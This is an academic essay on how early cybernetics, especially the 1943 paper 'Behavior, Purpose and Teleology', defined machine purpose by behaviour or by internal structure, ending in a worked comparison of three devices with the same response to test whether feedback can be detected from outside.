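# Behaviour and internal structure in early cybernetic definitions of machine purpose

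## Purpose, behaviour and machines before 1943

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It took shape in the United States during the 1940s, among mathematicians, engineers and physiologists who saw similarities between living things and certain new machines, such as torpedoes that steer towards a ship. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named the field in 1948, and his colleagues wanted to say when a machine has a purpose in terms a physicist could accept. Purpose was central enough that in 1944 Wiener, John von Neumann and Howard Aiken proposed calling their circle the Teleological Society, as Nahas (2025) recounts in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on the idea of purpose in twentieth-century science.

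An observer can look for a machine's purpose in what the machine does or in how its parts fit together. Early cyberneticians tried both approaches. Psychologists studying animals had already argued over much the same choice for a generation.

### The trouble with goals

Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends or purposes. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). When a cat waits at a hole in order to catch a mouse, the catch seems to explain the waiting, yet it comes later and may never happen. Physicists explain an event by what came before it, but anyone who treats a goal as a cause has to hold that a later event caused an earlier one, which philosophers call backward causation. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the founding paper of cybernetics, gave this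 as the chief reason teleology had been discredited. They thought scientists should have kept studying purpose when they rejected backward causation.

Human purposes can easily be explained without treating a future event as a cause. A traveller's wish to arrive causes the journey, and the wish exists before the journey starts. But no outside observer can inspect the traveller's mind, and the explanation does not cover a plant or a torpedo unless one is willing to put something like a wish inside them. Vitalists, who held that living things contain a special directing force, were willing to do something similar for organisms, but most of the people in this history were trying to avoid it.

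Even if a machine's movements look directed at something, a critic can reply that the purpose belongs to the engineer. A knife has a purpose only because someone made it or uses it to cut, whereas an animal seems to pursue its own growth and survival by its own activity. Nahas traces this contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose back to Aristotle and Kant, who both took intrinsic purpose to be a mark of living things.

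### Behaviourism without purpose and with it

In 1890 the psychologist William James proposed a test for the presence of a mind based on behaviour alone. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will stick to a card laid over it and stay there, but Romeo will climb a wall built between him and Juliet. James called this difference "the fixed end, the varying means", and *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, treats it as the starting point from which American psychology then moved away.

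John B. Watson (1913) declared in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* that the theoretical goal of psychology is the prediction and control of behaviour, and that introspection, a subject's report on his or her own experience, forms no essential part of its methods. His programme, behaviourism, took over the reflex from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. A stimulus sets off a response, and learning attaches old responses to new stimuli. In this scheme causes always come before effects, and nothing is a goal. The British psychologist William McDougall objected in 1923 that the mechanists could not sustain this scheme, and that their "drives" and "determining tendencies" were purpose under other names.

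Another group at Harvard, whom Nahas calls purposive behaviourists, wanted to keep both Watson's insistence on observable behaviour and the concept of purpose. The main figures were the philosophers Ralph Barton Perry and Edwin Holt and the psychologist Edward Tolman, who had studied under both. They held that purpose is an observable feature of what the whole animal does in its surroundings.

Tolman distinguished "molar" descriptions of behaviour, such as a rat running a maze, from "molecular" ones that list muscle contractions. An experiment by his student D. A. Macfarlane shows why Tolman thought the distinction mattered. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze to reach food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. If the rats had learned a chain of swimming movements, each set off by its own stimulus, they should have had to learn the maze again, since wading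 involves different movements and sensations. They needed one run to adjust and then did as well as before. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* concludes that the rats had learned where the food was and how to get there. The result is strong evidence against fixed chains of movements but weaker evidence about purpose, because it could also be explained entirely by a map inside the rats.

In 1915 Holt described an imaginary swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side, connected to a fin on the other. When light from a lamp strikes the spot, the fin beats and the creature turns. With only this reflex, it can only swim in circles. If it also has a second spot and fin, crossed the other way, each turn that goes too far brings light onto the opposite spot, which turns the creature back, so it swims to the lamp. A further reflex that responds to heat would stop it from burning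 itself. Holt compared the single reflex to a rocket that flies wherever it happened to point. Nobody can describe what the creature with two reflexes does without mentioning the lamp, and for Holt, purpose consisted in that reference to an outside object.

Holt also replied to the charge of backward causation. He rejected the picture of causes as beads on a string, with each state of a thing pushing the next. He held that a law of nature states a constant relation between one thing and another, as the law of falling bodies relates the stone to the earth. A law of behaviour would relate the animal to the object it seeks in the same way, so nothing in the future would need to act. Although Holt defined purpose by behaviour, he persuades his reader by describing the internal wiring that produces it.

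Perry was less sure that behaviour was enough to establish purpose. In 1917 he sorted the cases that others had called purposive into three kinds of adjustment: keeping a balance, as a thermostat does; reaching a new balance, as in growth; and preparing for a disturbance. In each, the response varies with the environment and the outcome stays the same. He allowed that it might be useful to call this purpose, but saw no ground for saying that the response happens *for the sake of* the outcome. He thought that acting for the sake of an outcome required learning. An animal that tries one action after another until something works has a standing tendency that determines what counts as success, and the separate actions are means of fulfilling that tendency.

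He also saw that the object of a purpose may not exist, as when a person hunts for a pin in a room that contains none. This search cannot be the relation to the pin that Holt described, so the observer has to say something about the searcher. Tolman faced a similar problem. His student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring purposes while claiming to observe them. By 1928 Tolman had conceded that he inferred them, but he insisted that what he inferred was still objective because it did not depend on introspection. The school had set out to find purpose in behaviour, but two of its three leading members came to treat behaviour as evidence for something in the animal.

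It is hard to say how much of this reached Wiener. Nahas reports that Wiener took courses by Holt and Perry at Harvard between 1911 and 1913 and later corresponded with Perry from Cambridge. Wiener's ideas closely resemble theirs, as critics remarked as early as 1950, but Nahas calls the evidence of influence "limited and circumstantial". The 1943 paper has no references. In a 1942 letter, Wiener wrote that no behaviourist had ever really understood the possibilities of behaviour, which suggests that he knew the school but did not think he was continuing it. His co-author Arturo Rosenblueth had another route to the subject, as a physiologist who had worked for years with Walter Cannon, known for his research on how the body keeps its internal conditions steady.

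### Feedback and the thermostat

Perry's thermostat example predates cybernetics by a quarter of a century, and it is still the simplest way to introduce the engineers' vocabulary. The thermostat and the furnace can be treated as one system. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a system's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that changes it. Here the output is heat, and the most important input is the temperature of the air around the sensor.

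The state of a system is the part of its present condition that affects what it will do next. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns a furnace on when the air falls to 19 and off when the air reaches 21. At 20 degrees, the furnace is on if the room is warming from 19 and off if it is cooling from 21. An observer who knows only the present temperature cannot tell whether the furnace is on. The observer also needs to know the system's state, or to work it out from a record of earlier temperatures.

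Feedback is present when a system's output affects its input. A furnace warms the air around a sensor, and the sensor controls the furnace. In negative feedback, the difference between the present state and a target state triggers action that reduces the difference. If the target is 21°C and an open window cools the room to 18°C, the furnace lights and runs until the room is back at 21°C. In positive feedback, a deviation triggers action that increases it. If the switch were wired backwards, the furnace would burn when the room was too warm and make it warmer still. The howl of a microphone held too near its own loudspeaker is another example. A heater on a timer has no feedback, because it comes on at six in the morning whatever the temperature of the room.

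The thermostat responds to the room's present temperature and the present position of the dial, not to the 20 degrees that the room will later reach. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a later chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes this as a circle of present causes and present effects. This account removes the need for backward causation, at least for machines of this kind, because it shows how something can reliably reach a target without the target acting in advance. It does not settle whether everything that works this way has a purpose, or answer Perry's doubt about the thermostat.

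Feedback loops had been in use since antiquity. In the third century BC Ktesibios of Alexandria kept the water in a clock at a constant level with a device much like the float valve in a modern toilet tank. James Watt's governor of 1788 kept a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine sped up, two metal balls spun faster and moved outwards, which reduced the flow of steam. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories used negative feedback to stabilise telephone amplifiers, with no moving parts in the loop. By then engineers could draw the feedback loop as a diagram and recognise it in all these devices. The target-seeking torpedo became the cyberneticians' favourite example of a servomechanism, a powered machine that corrects its own output by negative feedback.

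### The anti-aircraft predictor

On 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his help (Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 1994). His offer led to a project with the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper directly to this work.

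A shell could take up to twenty seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gunner had to aim at where the aircraft would be. Assuming a straight course would fail if the pilot weaved. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Najafi and Galison (2003) describe Wiener's solution. Radar tracked the aircraft, and the machine built a statistical description of its motion over the last several tens of seconds and used it to calculate a future position. The machine started afresh with each aircraft, and Wiener found that data from one pilot was a poor guide to another pilot's movements.

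Wiener had no access to the cockpit, so he treated the pilot and aeroplane as a single system that he knew only by its track. If the aeroplane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the cause might be a design fault, a clumsy hand or a gusting wind, but the machine's prediction would be the same. Engineers call a system studied in this way a black box, or closed box. "Black box" came from wartime radar work, where it meant a circuit that anyone could use without understanding its layout. In a note to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener defined it as apparatus that performs a definite operation on its present and past input, through a structure we need not know. An open box is one whose parts and connections the investigator knows.

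The predictor failed as a weapon. It never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. Yet the officials who saw it run found it uncanny, because it seemed to anticipate what a person meant to do. On Galison's reading, this impression led Wiener to apply his analysis of the enemy more widely. He had described the enemy by inputs and outputs because he had no other information. He then applied the same analysis to the gunner on his own side, although he could have questioned him, and treated him too as a servomechanism with certain delays. He went on to extend it to human intention in general, and by late 1944 he was inviting the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring to send him a list of mental states to reduce in the same way.

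Galison's account persuasively explains how a makeshift became a doctrine. It explains less well where the doctrine came from, since Holt had already placed purpose in outward behaviour in peacetime, without an enemy in mind. Galison does not claim that the doctrine could have arisen only through the war, and Najafi and Galison note that Wiener thought of himself as extending behaviourism. The reasoning that Galison attributes to Wiener also has a gap. Najafi objected that we predict natural events without attributing intentions to nature. Galison answered that Wiener was instead claiming that a good enough predicting machine could reproduce everything there is to intention. But the predictor contained no statement of the pilot's aim. It forecast a position from earlier positions, and would have treated a drifting balloon the same way.

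### One machine, two descriptions

A behavioural description of a system gives its inputs, its outputs and the relations between them, and leaves out its internal structure. A structural description gives the system's parts and their organisation. For a thermostat, the behavioural description is a long record of temperatures and the heat that followed them. The structural description might include a metal strip that bends as it warms, an electrical contact, a dial that shifts the contact, and a wire to the furnace.

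The claim that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room near 20 degrees can rest on a record of the room's temperature or on a description of the device's parts. The record supports the claim because the room returns to 20 after cold nights and open windows, and the parts support it because the dial fixes the contact at 20 and the contact controls the furnace. The two descriptions usually agree. But if the fuel runs out, the room goes cold while the dial still stands at 20, and only the structure supports the claim. For a deep cellar, only the behaviour would support a similar claim. The cellar stays at nearly one temperature all year and returns to it after someone has left the door open, although no part of it measures the temperature or acts on a difference. Anyone who says that a machine has a goal has to decide which description the claim rests on, and what to conclude when the other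 one disagrees.

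## The 1943 definition of purpose

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", published in *Philosophy of Science*, Rosenblueth and colleagues had two aims: to define the behavioural study of natural events and classify behaviour, and to stress the importance of the concept of purpose. The first aim committed them to describing things from outside, but in pursuing the second they appealed several times to what goes on inside. Readers still disagree about whether they defined purpose by outward behaviour or by internal workings.

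### Two methods of study

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" begins with any object that an investigator has separated from its surroundings for study. The paper's "behavioristic" method describes the object's behaviour and leaves out its structure. The alternative, which the paper calls "functional" analysis, studies the object's internal organisation and treats its relations to the surroundings as incidental. "Structural description" is a clearer name for this, because most people now take a thing's function to be what it does or what it is for.

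"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls its omission of internal structure fundamental. The definitions that follow can therefore be tested by whether they put two objects in the same class when both always give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever the objects contain. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1945, in a passage that Nahas quotes, that different physical structures can produce the same output from the same input.

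"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change in an object that an observer can detect from outside, so a falling stone and a rusting nail both behave. According to the paper, so broad a term is useless until it is divided. The paper divides behaviour into active and passive, active behaviour into purposeful and random, purposeful behaviour into feedback and non-feedback, and feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. It further divides only one class from each split and calls the other "an amorphous remainder".

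### Where the energy comes from

In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its output. In passive behaviour, the energy comes directly from the input, as when someone throws a ball, or stays outside the object throughout, as when a bird soars on moving air.

An outside observer can usually tell whether an object has an internal source of energy, such as a fuel tank or a muscle, by comparing the energy it takes in with the energy it gives out. A torpedo that drives itself through a mile of water gives out more energy than it takes in on the way, so it must carry a store. This comparison fails when intake and output match. For example, a motor that runs directly from the mains and one that runs from a battery the mains keeps charged may draw and deliver the same power. The observer then has to unplug both and see which keeps running. The behavioural method allows this because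 the observer's interventions also count as inputs.

Because purposeful behaviour is a subdivision of active behaviour, this first split limits what can count as purposeful. It excludes a compass needle, which has no energy of its own, even though the needle's return to north whenever someone turns it away looks a little like pursuing a goal. This can be decided without examining the inside of the compass. The split also excludes a hawk soaring in search of prey, at least while it does not flap its wings. Nahas notes that in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass as an example.

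Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist in Wiener's circle, recalled the ideas behind the paper differently in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. He wrote that the problem had turned out to be about signals travelling in closed paths, and that energy was irrelevant to it. This fits the 1943 paper's discussion of feedback but not its classification as a whole, which begins with energy.

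### Roulette, clock, gun and torpedo

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or in time, with another object or event. A torpedo that strikes a ship reaches such a correlation in space. They call all other active behaviour purposeless, or random.

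"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the claim, made by some, that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed precisely to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it performs, since anyone can fire it at random. The paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and takes "servomechanism" to be the name for machines of this sort.

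An observer who knew nothing about designers could agree that the roulette wheel is purposeless after watching a few thousand spins and finding that no number came up more often than its share. The clock is a harder case because its hands keep a definite correlation in time with the movement of the sun. Only the word "final" in the definition excludes it from the purposeful class, since the hands pass twelve and carry on, with no resting place that could count as a goal.

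The gun is a harder case. An observer could distinguish it from the torpedo by moving the ship after firing, since the torpedo would turn and the shell would not. But this is a test for feedback, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats as a further division within purposeful behaviour. One of the paper's examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a machine set to strike a luminous object, although the machine is insensitive to light. From outside, that machine looks just like an aimed gun, because it goes where someone pointed it and hits the object if nothing has moved. Yet the paper counts the machine as purposeful and the gun as not. No record of inputs and outputs would separate the two, and the paper describes no internal difference that would. One could perhaps count the person who sets the machine as part of it, but then the gunner ought to count as part of the gun.

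"Intrinsically" is also a puzzling word in a behavioural paper. Nahas objects that the 1943 usage is so far from the traditional meaning, a purpose that belongs to the thing itself, that it is no longer clear what an extrinsic purpose would be. A roulette wheel serves a casino's purposes, yet the paper calls it purposeless. In a weaker sense that would fit the paper's examples, a purpose is intrinsic if someone who had never heard of the machine's maker could discover it from the machine's performance. This sense is consistent with the behavioural method, but it does not answer Nahas's objection, because the navy that launches a torpedo still decides what the torpedo is for.

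### Purpose as a physiological fact

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew that "may be interpreted" was vague, since almost any behaviour may be interpreted as directed at something. They replied that the concept of purpose is based on our awareness of "voluntary activity", and that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact", not an arbitrary interpretation. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects that purpose, and the movements follow automatically, without the person commanding particular muscles to contract in a particular order. They thought physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary action because stimulating the motor regions of the brain sets off the outgoing pathways to the muscles but not a purpose.

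This passage departs from the behavioural method. An observer limited to inputs and outputs has no access to the drinker's awareness, or to the nervous system, where one would have to look for the point at which a purpose starts the movement. Such an observer could still hold down the drinker's arm. Someone who wants the water will use the other hand or bend down to the glass, while a current applied to one spot in the brain should go on driving the same muscles. This is William James's test of fixed ends and varying means. It would have suited the behavioural method much better than an appeal to awareness, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not propose it.

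The passage on voluntary action is better read as an argument that purposes are real and that science needs the concept than as a definition of purpose. The definition comes earlier in the 1943 paper and does not mention awareness, and if awareness were necessary, the torpedo would not qualify. Some readers have nevertheless taken the passage for the definition. *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (2018), which uses the classification to grade how systems cope with change, gives "awareness of voluntary activity" as the 1943 definition of purpose. The argument from voluntary action also has a gap, because it draws on human action and Rosenblueth and colleagues never explained how the result carries over to a machine.

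After discussing machines, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition of purposeful behaviour is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", meaning that no definite procedure of observation determines when it applies. The paper keeps the concept because it is useful. Its position is roughly that an outside observer cannot distinguish purposeful from random behaviour.

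### Feedback and the striking snake

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow hoped to gain precision by next dividing purposeful behaviour according to whether it involves feedback. Engineers, they wrote, used "feed-back" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns as input. Their example was an electrical amplifier with positive feedback, an odd choice given Black's earlier work on negative feedback at Bell Laboratories. In the narrow sense, which they adopted, the margin of error between an object and its goal controls the object's behaviour. This is negative feedback, and they called purposeful behaviour that uses it "teleological". *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) also counts positive feedback as teleological, but the 1943 definition excludes it.

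The paper describes negative feedback as the use of "signals from the goal" to hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. If the goal is a lamp, the signal is the lamp's light falling on the machine. That light is an input like any other, so the phrase need not refer to the machine's circuits. The phrase fits a thermostat less well, because a temperature of 20 degrees is not an object and gives off no signals. Near the end, the paper offers a description that easily fits a thermostat, defining the error as the difference between the machine's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

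While dividing purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without feedback, they wrote that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." This seems to undo the division, since it would leave the class without feedback empty. Yet they went on to give examples of that class. Besides the machine that is insensitive to light, they described a snake striking at a frog, and a frog at a fly, with no information from the prey once the movement has begun. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* repeats both the sentence and the class without noting the conflict.

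In a footnote, Nahas suggests resolving the inconsistency by recognising that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "feedback" in two senses. On his reading, a signal from the goal has to start any purposeful behaviour, but such signals continue to adjust the action only in teleological behaviour. When a snake strikes at a frog, the sight of the frog starts and aims the strike, but the snake does not correct it after that.

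The paper's wording gives Nahas's reading good support. The sentence after the troublesome one requires signals from the goal "at some time", while the definition of non-feedback behaviour excludes only signals that modify the activity in the course of the behaviour. But his reading does not fully resolve the difficulty. A single signal at the start does not correct an error, so it is not *negative* feedback as the paper defines it a few lines earlier, and Nahas's reading therefore implies that the paper used its own technical term loosely straight after defining it. Nor does his reading cover the machine that is insensitive to light, which never receives a signal from its goal, though the person who set it may have.

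One could also defend the sentence by considering a longer stretch of behaviour. A snake that misses may look again and strike again, so the hunt as a whole has feedback although no single strike does. That would explain the cautious "may be considered", but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not suggest it.

Their evidence about the snake came from inside the animal. They argued that its strike is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before it ends. An observer could test this equally well from outside by moving the frog just after the strike begins. A snake under continuous feedback would swerve towards the frog's new position, and a snake without it would hit the place where the frog had been. The division between feedback and non-feedback behaviour therefore looks more usable than the one above it, although it depends on the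 concept of feedback, which few people had examined. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that the paper's critics and defenders alike accepted feedback on more or less intuitive grounds.

Continuous feedback is the more effective kind of control, especially when the goal moves, but it can make a machine overshoot the goal, then overcorrect by more each time, and so miss it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared this to the tremor of patients with damage to the cerebellum.

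### Cats, bloodhounds and orders of prediction

The last division separates feedback behaviour that anticipates where a goal will be from feedback behaviour that does not. An amoeba moves towards the source it reacts to, but there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

An observer can distinguish predictive from non-predictive pursuit by the tracks alone. A pursuer that always heads for a moving target's present position follows a path that bends as the target moves, while one that aims ahead takes a straighter path. The tracks show that a pursuer aims ahead, but not how. It can also meet a moving target by turning to keep it at a constant angle, without calculating a future position. The behavioural method rightly puts this pursuer in the same class as one that calculates, because their tracks may be identical.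 Reading "predictive" to mean that the animal has a forecast in its head adds something to the 1943 definition.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then ranks predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower should foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of higher order still. The paper does not explain how to count the order in this last case, and it gives no test for any of the orders. A single good throw would not show the order of the prediction, but an experimenter could vary the target's speed and the stone's weight separately and see whether the thrower allowed for both.

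"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that prediction requires an animal to distinguish time and at least one direction in space. It concludes that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information, with the strength of the scent indicating distance. Hearing and especially sight locate things more accurately, and so allow better prediction. Here the paper infers the dog's behaviour from its sense of smell, although an observer could see the dog follow every bend of the trail.

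"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also recognises that internal structure limits behaviour. A machine that follows a moving light predictively needs a photoelectric cell and a structure able to interpret what the cell registers. The paper suggests that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably does not permit third- or fourth-order predictions, that humans may be capable of quite high orders, and that this may account for some of the difference between human behaviour and that of other mammals. These claims about structure explain why an animal falls into one class of behaviour rather than another, but they do not define the classes. A rat that made a fourth-order prediction would be classed as a fourth-order predictor, and physiologists would have to revise their account of its nervous system.

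### Machines and organisms

Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged how arbitrary their classification was. Each division was based on a feature they found interesting, and these features were largely unrelated. They could equally have divided behaviour by whether output is proportional to input, or by whether it is continuous. They preferred their scheme because it isolates predictive behaviour, which they hoped would lead to increasingly complex tests of organisms, and because it emphasises the importance of purpose. It also shows that the same behavioural analysis applies to machines and living things.

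"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" qualifies this last claim by describing deep structural differences between organisms and machines. In its account, organisms consist mainly of colloids with large, complex protein molecules, and machines mainly of metal. Machines rely on doing one thing very fast, whereas organisms have many slow parts working at once. A television receiver builds its picture one point at a time, at about 20 million points a second, while the fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second. The human eye makes up for this with some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods. An engineer who wanted a robot that behaved like an animal would build it from metal and vacuum tubes, not protein.

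Pickering writes that the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans, but it did so only for behaviour. Nahas more exactly describes the comparison as an analogy between two relations. A torpedo is related to its target ship as a cat is to a mouse, and this can hold however little the torpedo resembles the cat. The argument would fail if purpose depended on a thing's materials or the details of its construction, so Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had a strong motive for defining purpose by behaviour.

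### Teleology and causality

The paper ends with remarks on causality that have puzzled most people who have tried to explain them. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow declined to discuss causality at length, but declared that purposefulness as they defined it was "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They also denied that teleology was the opposite of determinism, since teleological and non-teleological systems could both be deterministic. In the last sentence they described causality as a one-way, relatively irreversible "functional relationship", and wrote that teleology "is concerned with behavior, not with functional relationships".

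Nahas considers several explanations. The authors may have had circular causation in mind, in which a machine's output affects its input and so its later output. He calls this plausible, but points out that they made the claim about *purposefulness*, which includes behaviour without feedback. Alternatively, they may have meant that talk of purpose is only a convenient description and explains nothing. Some biologists later took them this way, and the authors' repeated insistence that the concept is useful partly supports this reading. But it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the purpose of a voluntary act is a fact and not a matter of interpretation.

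Nahas himself prefers to return to the two methods of study. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "functional" to describe structural analysis. If "functional relationship" has the same meaning, the last sentence assigns causes to the structural description and purposes to the behavioural one. Asking whether a goal causes the behaviour that leads to it would then mix the two descriptions, and the problem of backward causation could not arise.

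Another reason to think Nahas is right is that only a special sense of "functional" keeps Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow from contradicting themselves. In mathematics, a functional relationship is the dependence of one quantity on another. If they had meant that, they would have been denying that the study of behaviour deals with such relationships, after defining it on their first page as the study of how output relates to input. Nahas's reading makes their closing claim clearer, but not convincing. They defined teleological behaviour as behaviour that the error *controls*, and control is a causal notion. A torpedo whose course merely happened to match a ship's movements would not be under the control of its error. The definition that they thought had made teleology precise therefore brings causality into the behavioural description.

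### Behavioural and structural readings

The philosopher Richard Taylor replied to the 1943 paper in 1950, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Wimsatt reports that Taylor and later critics objected mainly to the paper's "black box" assumptions, so they evidently read it as a behavioural account. Nahas also considers the paper's method behavioural, and holds that its authors kept to that method throughout their classification. In his view, they defined even negative feedback purely by observable inputs and outputs, without appeal to internal structure.

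Others have read the paper as a theory about how purposeful things are built. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper on AI assistants that decide for themselves when to act, credits the 1943 paper with showing that goal-directedness is "a structural property", on the grounds that a system can sense a gap between its current state and a target state and act to reduce it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, identifies the 1943 paper's position with what the philosopher Ernest Nagel called the systems view, on which a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. *Behavior, Organization, Substance* (2014) combines the two readings by presenting the classification as one of behaviour and then defining the teleological class by the presence of a feedback loop.

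The text supports Nahas's reading of the definitions. A feedback loop is an arrangement of parts, and it may not be visible to someone who has only a record of inputs and outputs. The 1943 paper instead requires that the object's behaviour depend on its distance from the goal. An observer can measure that distance and see whether the behaviour changes with it. The paper never requires a component that registers the distance, as Ferreira's summary does. It measures error from the final state "interpreted as the purpose", and the observer does the interpreting. Ferreira describes how an engineer would build such a machine, which is a reasonable inference from the paper but not its definition. Okasha's comparison is less clearly structural than it looks, since by his own account Nagel also wanted a purely behavioural definition.

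Nahas's "throughout" goes too far if it is meant to cover the arguments as well as the definitions. The authors appealed to the speed of nerve impulses, the bloodhound's nose and the nervous systems of rats. In each case they used structure as evidence that some behaviour belongs in a class, or to explain why it does, and an observer could have reached the same conclusion from outside. In the passage on voluntary action, however, they relied on an inner fact to show that purpose is more than a way of speaking. Teleological behaviour is by definition a kind of purposeful behaviour, so the vagueness they admitted in the wider class remains in the narrower one. An observer can establish that a torpedo's course depends on its distance from a ship, but still has to interpret reaching the ship as the goal.

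## Whether feedback can be recognised from outside

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined teleological behaviour as purposeful behaviour controlled by the margin of error between an object and its goal. They intended this definition to be behavioural, which requires that an observer can detect the control without opening the machine. But if two machines can behave alike when only one contains a feedback loop, calling only that one teleological relies on its structure. Three simple devices are enough to test whether feedback can be detected from behaviour alone.

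### Three devices with the same response

Each device has an input r, which someone sets, and an output x, which should come to equal r. The first is a servo, short for servomechanism. A motor drives a pointer along a scale, a sensor reads the pointer's position x, and a circuit subtracts x from r. The motor runs at a speed proportional to the difference:

x' = K(r − x)

Here x' is the rate at which x changes, and K is 2 per second. The pointer therefore moves at two units per second when the gap is one unit, and at one unit per second when the gap is half a unit.

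The second device is a resistor connected to a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The input r is the voltage applied to the resistor, and the output x is the voltage across the capacitor. Current flows through the resistor in proportion to the difference between these voltages, charging the capacitor until the voltages are equal. With a resistor of 500,000 ohms and a capacitor of one microfarad, the output follows the servo's equation exactly, with the same K. Engineers call this circuit a lag because its output trails its input. It is passive, meaning it has no power supply of its own.

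The third device, a pre-programmed actuator, has a motor and a pointer but no sensor to measure the pointer's position. When r jumps by one unit, a clock starts and the motor follows a stored schedule of speeds, running at 2e^(−2t) units per second t seconds after the jump.

If r changes from 0 to 1, the output of all three devices follows the same curve, x = 1 − e^(−2t). It reaches 0.63 after half a second, 0.86 after one second and 0.98 after two. The clock controls the speed of the actuator's pointer, but an observer who sees the pointer slow down as it nears the mark will naturally think that the remaining gap controls it.

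The observer could expose an actuator that has a schedule only for sudden jumps by changing r slowly and steadily. But an engineer could replace the schedule with a calculator that works out, from the history of r alone, how fast the servo's motor would be running. If both pointers start at the same place, this actuator will match the servo for every r without using x. As long as only the motor moves the pointer, no record of tracking, however long, can show that the device uses feedback.

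### The effect of a push

Suppose that r stays at 1, the output has settled there, and something then pushes the output upwards at 0.4 units per second for one second. This could be a hand on the pointer of the servo or the actuator, or a current of 0.4 microamps fed into the lag's capacitor.

The actuator's pointer moves by 0.4 and stays there. The improved actuator does no better, since r has not changed. In the servo, the motor drives the pointer back as soon as the pointer leaves the mark. If y is the displacement from the mark, then y' = 0.4 − 2y during the push, and after one second y = 0.2(1 − e^(−2)), or about 0.17. When the push ends, the displacement shrinks to about 0.02 within another second and soon becomes negligible.

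If the push continued indefinitely, the servo's displacement would level off at 0.2, where the motor's return speed of 2 × 0.2 equals the speed of the push. Weinberger (2025) argues in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that typical feedback mechanisms do not keep their variables constant, contrary to a common assumption. The servo illustrates this, because its motor runs only while there is a gap. A larger K would make the gap smaller without removing it. An observer looking for feedback should therefore expect the output to move, but less than the push alone would have moved it.

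The push lets an observer tell the servo from the actuator without opening either, but not from the lag, whose voltage also rises by about 0.17 and then returns.

| | Servo | Passive lag | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output one second after r jumps from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Displacement at the end of the push | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Displacement one second later | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
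| Energy that moves the output when r jumps | own supply | source of r | own supply |
| Separate part that compares x with r | yes | no | no |

An observer could not tell the servo from the lag by changing the size or pattern of the push, because both obey the same equation and so respond alike. The observer could instead measure the current that each draws from the source of r. When r jumps by one volt, the lag at first draws two microamps, while the servo needs to draw almost no current. Under the 1943 classification, the lag's behaviour is then passive and so cannot be purposeful.

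But a circuit can have its own energy supply without having feedback. Suppose an engineer adds a battery-powered amplifier that copies r and feeds the copy to the resistor. The battery changes the circuit's behaviour from passive to active, and the output still obeys the same equation, but the engineer has added nothing that measures the gap between x and r. An observer can now distinguish this circuit from the servo only by examining their parts.

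### What counts as feedback

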